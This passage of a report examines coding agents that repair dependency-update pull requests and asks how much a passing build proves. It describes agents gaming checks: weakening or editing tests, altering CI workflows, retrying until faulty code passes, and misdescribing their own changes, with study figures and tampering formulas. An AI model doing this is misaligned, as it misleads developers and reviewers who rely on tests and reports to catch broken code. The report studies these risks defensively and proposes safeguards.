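| Updates that needed repair (*Update from Hell*) | November 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI | 49.3%, or 56.7% with DepUpgrader |

The table does not show how fast models are improving, because the tasks differ so much. Rerunning DepBench with a current model would show that better.

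### Agents that repair a bot's pull request

Code-hosting companies now sell this combination of bot and agent. GitLab (2026) launched its version in public beta on 16 July. When its scanner finds a vulnerable dependency, GitLab opens a merge request to update it to the nearest fixed version. If CI fails, an agent reads the error logs, the library's changelog and the code that uses the library. The agent then commits a repair to the same branch and reruns CI. If it can't get CI to pass, it stops and posts what it found.

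GitLab never merges the agent's changes automatically, and its *Agentic breaking change resolution* advises developers to review them before merging. A bug report on the beta, *Bug*, describes a test project in which the agent did not repair the broken merge requests.

On GitHub, a person decides when to call the agent. Since March 2026, a developer can write "@copilot Fix the failing tests" on a pull request, and Copilot will push its changes to that branch (GitHub, *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request*, 2026). In April, GitHub added the option to assign a vulnerability alert to Copilot, Claude or Codex (*Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation*, 2026). The agent opens a draft pull request and tries to fix any failing tests. A developer can assign several agents to the same alert and compare their work, which might capture some of the gain that DepBench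 suggests. GitHub warns that the patches may be incomplete and tells users to review them.

GitLab calls an agent when a build fails, which is an easy rule to apply but misses updates that need a repair and still pass. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* tried to predict which updates need repair from little more than the pull request's title. Sending the fifth of updates rated riskiest to an agent would have caught 37 of the 72 that needed repair, at 2.7 calls for each one caught, compared with 6.9 if every update were sent. That saves money but misses almost half of the updates that need repair, so it would work better alongside the failed-build rule than in place of it.

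Combining an agent with auto-merge creates a new risk. When an agent commits to a bot's branch, the pull request still appears under the bot's name. A merge rule that checks only whether Dependabot opened the pull request could then accept the agent's code. Projects that use both should check the author of every commit and turn off auto-merge when an agent has added one.

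## What does a green build show when an agent wrote the change?

A green build is weaker evidence when an agent wrote the change because an agent, unlike a dependency-update bot, can edit the tests or keep revising faulty code until they pass. It probably matters more that agents write new code, which is more likely to be wrong than a new version number, and that a project's existing tests often don't run it.

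### Why a bot's green build counts as evidence

The case for trusting a bot's green build rests partly on three limits on what the bot does:

1. It edits only version files, so the rest of the project stays as it was when the tests last passed.
2. It cannot alter the tests, which people wrote before the update existed.
3. It does not revise its work until the tests pass.

Because of these limits, nobody has tailored the update to the project's tests. `mongodb`'s developers have never seen the example website's test suite. If version 2.1 puts the articles in the wrong order, a test that checks the order will fail, and the bot can do nothing about it.

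A coding agent has none of these limits. For the same update, it can rewrite the sorting instruction, which is the reason to use an agent. It can also change the order that the test expects, or try one edit after another until the test passes.

### Exceptions on both sides

Bots sometimes change the checks too, because they update CI components, test frameworks and linters like any other dependency. A new version of a test framework could stop recognizing some of the website's test files, run the rest and report success. That would be an accident, since the framework's developers gain nothing when one website's build passes.

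Bots can also try more than once. If `mongodb` 2.3.5 fails one of the website's tests, the bot will propose 2.3.6 when it comes out. But the library's authors did not write 2.3.6 to pass that test, so it is no more tailored to the website's tests than 2.3.5 was.

Projects can also prevent an agent's edits to the tests from affecting the result. DepBench copied the held-out tests into the project only after the agent had finished, so any edits the agent had made to those files had no effect. A project could do something similar by running its base branch's tests on the agent's change.

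A total ban on editing tests would block some correct work, because some updates make existing tests out of date. *Update from Hell* reports that the original developers removed tests in 39 of DepBench's 203 tasks.

Telling an agent to leave a file alone is easier than setting up a ban, but less reliable. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes a maintainer who told the agent Devin "Don't edit this file at all" after it had changed the wrong file. Devin's next revision did not fully undo the edit, so the maintainer had to ask again.

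### How often do agents change tests and CI files?

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of an agent with 95,759 that did not, all from the same 391 Java repositories. Adjusted for the size of the change, the odds that a pull request added tests were about 50% higher when an agent took part. The odds that it modified existing tests were about 30% lower, and the odds that it deleted tests were 20% to 50% lower.

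This is reassuring about wholesale deletion, but the study covers only merged changes, and reviewers may have rejected the worst changes. It also cannot distinguish tampering from a legitimate edit to an outdated test. DepBench tried to distinguish them and found tampering that decided the outcome in 5.6% of failed runs.

Agents edit CI files less often. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, found such edits in 2,383 of about 33,600 agent pull requests, or 7%. CI runs succeeded 75.6% of the time on pull requests that edited GitHub's workflow files and 74.9% of the time on the others. These pass rates can't establish Ghaleb's conclusion that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code, because a workflow that runs fewer tests is more likely to pass. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*,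 argue that when a pull request alters the workflow that validates it, a green check offers "zero independent assurance".

Human review could make up for this, but it is often missing. Soualhi and Suleiman examined merged pull requests that changed both a program's code and the files that build or deploy it, mostly CI workflows. Of 80 by agents, 56% were merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, compared with 19% of 79 similar ones by people. In a larger set of 687 by agents, 43% were merged this way. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found that reviewers often accept agents' edits to build files with little more than "Looks Good To Me".

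### Adding tampering to the formula

The earlier formula used *b*, the share of changes that are broken, and *d*, the share of broken changes that the tests catch. Let *t* be the share of those catchable changes that the agent lets through, for example by weakening a test or skipping a check. A broken change can now pass because the tests would have missed it anyway (1 − *d*) or because the agent stopped them from catching it (*dt*).

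**chance that a green change is broken = b(1 − d + dt) / (b(1 − d + dt) + 1 − b)**

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes and 300 of them are broken. The tests would catch 47% of the broken changes, or 141, and miss the other 159. If the agent's tampering hides 5% of those 141 from the tests, about seven more broken changes pass. That makes about 166 broken changes that pass, alongside 700 that work, so about 19% of green changes are broken.

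Without tampering, about 18.5% of green changes would be broken. The higher rate of faulty changes matters far more than tampering does. If only 5% of all changes were broken, as in the earlier bot example, 2.8% of green changes would be broken with the same tests and tampering.

These inputs are assumptions. The 5% for tampering is close to DepBench's rate. The 30% is set well below the best agent's failure rate on DepBench because everyday changes are usually easier.

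Tampering matters more when the tests are good, because there is more detection to remove. This table keeps *b* at 30%:

| Broken changes the tests catch | No tampering | Agent removes 5% of detection | Agent removes 50% of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 24.7% |
| 80% | 7.9% | 9.3% | 20.5% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 18.4% |

When tests are excellent, even a little tampering nearly doubles the share of green changes that are broken, so teams that have invested in their tests have the most reason to protect them.

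### Trying until the tests pass

Agents usually run the tests as they work. Agents using GPT-5.5 ran tests or a build in 161 to 193 of DepBench's 203 tasks, depending on the harness. This mostly helps, because a failed test can show the agent what to fix. But a test checks only a few examples, so an agent can pass it without solving the problem.

Suppose the website's test loads three sample articles and checks that the newest comes first. After the `mongodb` update, the agent's first attempt fails the test. Its second attempt only moves the newest article to the top, so the test passes but visitors still see the other articles in the wrong order. The agent didn't touch the test, so a rule against editing tests would not have prevented this.

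In the example of 1,000 changes, the tests stop 141 broken changes on the first attempt if there is no tampering. The effect of further attempts depends on how many of those changes the agent actually repairs.

| What happens to the 141 failed changes | Green changes that work | Green changes that are broken | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives up on all of them | 700 | 159 | 18.5% |
| Agent repairs all of them | 841 | 159 | 15.9% |
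| Agent repairs half, and the rest pass while still broken | about 770 | about 230 | 23% |
| Agent repairs none, and all pass while still broken | 700 | 300 | 30% |

Retrying makes a green build more trustworthy if nearly all the repairs are real. If more than about 26 of the 141 repairs are false, a green build is less trustworthy than if the agent had given up. In the last row, every broken change eventually passes, so a green build provides no information about whether a change is broken.

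An agent that can't solve a problem could still get close to that last row quickly. If each new faulty attempt had an independent 53% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 78% after two attempts, 90% after three and 98% after five. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistake, so the chance would rise more slowly.

There is some sign of this in real projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that within a repository, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a follow-up fix. But hard tasks also take more commits, so the extra attempts may not be the cause.

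### What happened to agents' real pull requests?

Most of the field evidence comes from the dataset in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which covers 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. Its detailed subset covers 33,596 of them, in 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. The data end on 1 August 2025, so they describe agents that newer ones have since replaced.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that people had merged 71.5% of the pull requests in this subset. The rate was 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance work. Each additional failed check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%. In a sample of 600 unmerged pull requests, 17% had failed their build or tests, and 38% were closed without meaningful human attention.

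Dependabot's merge rate was similar in active projects, at about 70%, but only half that across GitHub. Its CI results look better than the agents'. About 12% of its pull requests failed CI in the data from Rombaut and colleagues, while about a quarter of the agents' CI runs failed in Ghaleb's data. The comparison is rough because one pull request can have many runs and the Dependabot figure leaves out projects that were already failing.

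In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change.

| Author | Pull requests merged (Ehsani and colleagues) | CI runs passed (Ghaleb) | Reverts within 90 days (Kraishan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 64.1% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 79.1% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 72.4% | 10.5% |
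| Devin | 53.8% | 81.3% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 68.8% | 12.5% |
| People | not covered | not covered | 11.5% |

The CI column covers pull requests that did not change GitHub workflow files. Codex's pull requests passed CI least often, yet they had the highest merge rate and the fewest reverts. Devin's passed most often and had the most reverts. Developers gave the agents different tasks in different projects, and five agents are too few to establish a pattern. Still, a high pass rate did not guarantee that an agent's changes would last.

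The revert rates are probably overestimates for every group, because Kraishan counted any commit that looked like a revert and touched the pull request's most-changed file. Some of those commits must have undone other work.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a stricter measure. They looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in the original change, and had human annotators and a language model confirm the matches. Over the same period, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. The agent that made the original change also opened about 70% of the fixes.

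Other studies found little or no difference. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones in Python projects, and found that the agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that, at one company, developers opened a bug fix within a week more often after an AI-labelled pull request. But they also opened new features more often, by almost the same margin, so they may have been busier.

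Together, these results suggest that agents' merged changes were somewhat more likely to need fixing than people's, with large differences between agents. They do not suggest that a fifth of green changes were broken. Over the whole period that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, 4.5% of agents' merged changes needed a confirmed fix. With that rate and the same tests and tampering, the extended formula would put the share of agents' changes that were broken before testing at about 8%, not 30%. The true figure is probably higher, because the 4.5% leaves out faults that nobody noticed.

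Reviewers may also have removed some faults before merging, but *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests. About three-quarters were merged without further commits from a developer. The developer who started the agent may have read the code without commenting, so the amount of review is unclear.

The dataset also misses much of agents' work. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched commits instead of pull requests and found that a count based on pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show the use of Claude Code. Good results for agents that open pull requests may not hold for agents whose code goes straight into a developer's own commits.

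### Can the agent write the missing tests?

Agents also have advantages over bots. An agent can read the release notes, find the parts of the project that an update affects, write tests for them and explain what it changed. If the website has no test for the order of its articles, an agent could add one before updating `mongodb`, whereas a bot would merge the update without one.

A green build often leaves much of an agent's new code untested. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues ran the test suites of 44 projects on agents' merged changes (*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, 2026). Existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents added or changed in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In almost two-thirds of the Python pull requests, they ran none of those lines.

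Gaps in test coverage could matter much more than tampering. If tests catch 47% of the faults in the lines they run and none elsewhere, they would catch about 29% of the faults in the Java changes and 13% in the Python ones. If 30% of changes were broken and there was no tampering, about 23% of green Java changes and 27% of green Python changes would still be broken, so the Python tests would be barely better than no tests at filtering out broken changes.

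The tests agents wrote closed part of this gap. Where agents changed tests as well as code, their tests raised coverage of the new lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. Most of the improvement came from a minority of these pull requests, 36% in Java and 22% in Python. Many of the other Java changes already had full coverage, but in Python agents often added tests that did not run the code they had just written. About half of all agent pull requests that changed code did not change any tests.

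Coverage shows only that a test runs the code. Milanese and colleagues offer slightly better evidence, since they found that tests added by agents were more likely than people's to check a result. But neither study planted faults to see how many the agents' tests would catch, as Hejderup and Gousios did for library updates, so it's still uncertain whether agents' tests catch many real faults.

A green build is especially open to doubt when the same agent wrote the code and the test. If the agent wrongly believes that the website should list its oldest articles first, it will probably write both the code and the test that way, and the build will be green. A test that the agent writes before the update, and that passes on the old version, is more useful because it records how the website already behaves.

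Agents also struggle to notice when an existing test is outdated. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed even though they no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents relied on test failures to decide where to look.

An agent's explanation can direct a reviewer to the risky part of a change, but it cannot replace a check. Earlier work cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes. Release notes written by outsiders may also influence an agent that reads them.

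### What do code hosts require by default?

Code hosts treat some agents more cautiously than update bots. When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in May 2025, CI did not run on the agent's pull requests until someone with write access to the project approved it. That approval matters because a CI workflow can reach the project's passwords and access keys. If the project required an approving review, the person who had assigned the task to Copilot could not provide it. GitLab leaves developers to merge its agent's fixes themselves.

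A project's ordinary rules mostly determine whether an agent's change can be merged. If a GitHub project does not require any checks or reviews, an agent's change can be merged without them. Soualhi and Suleiman found that between 49% and 79% of agents' merged pull requests, depending on the dataset, had no comment or review from anyone but the author.

Rules that apply to an agent's account also don't cover agents that work under a developer's name. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to late 2025, but a search for the agent's own account found only 3.3% of them. A code host would have treated most of the others like the named developer's own commits.

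Soualhi and Suleiman recommend turning off auto-merge for any change to workflow or deployment files and requiring approval from a person other than the author. A rule based on files also works when nobody has disclosed that an agent wrote the change. A project could extend the rule to test files, although reviewers would then have to read many harmless additions.
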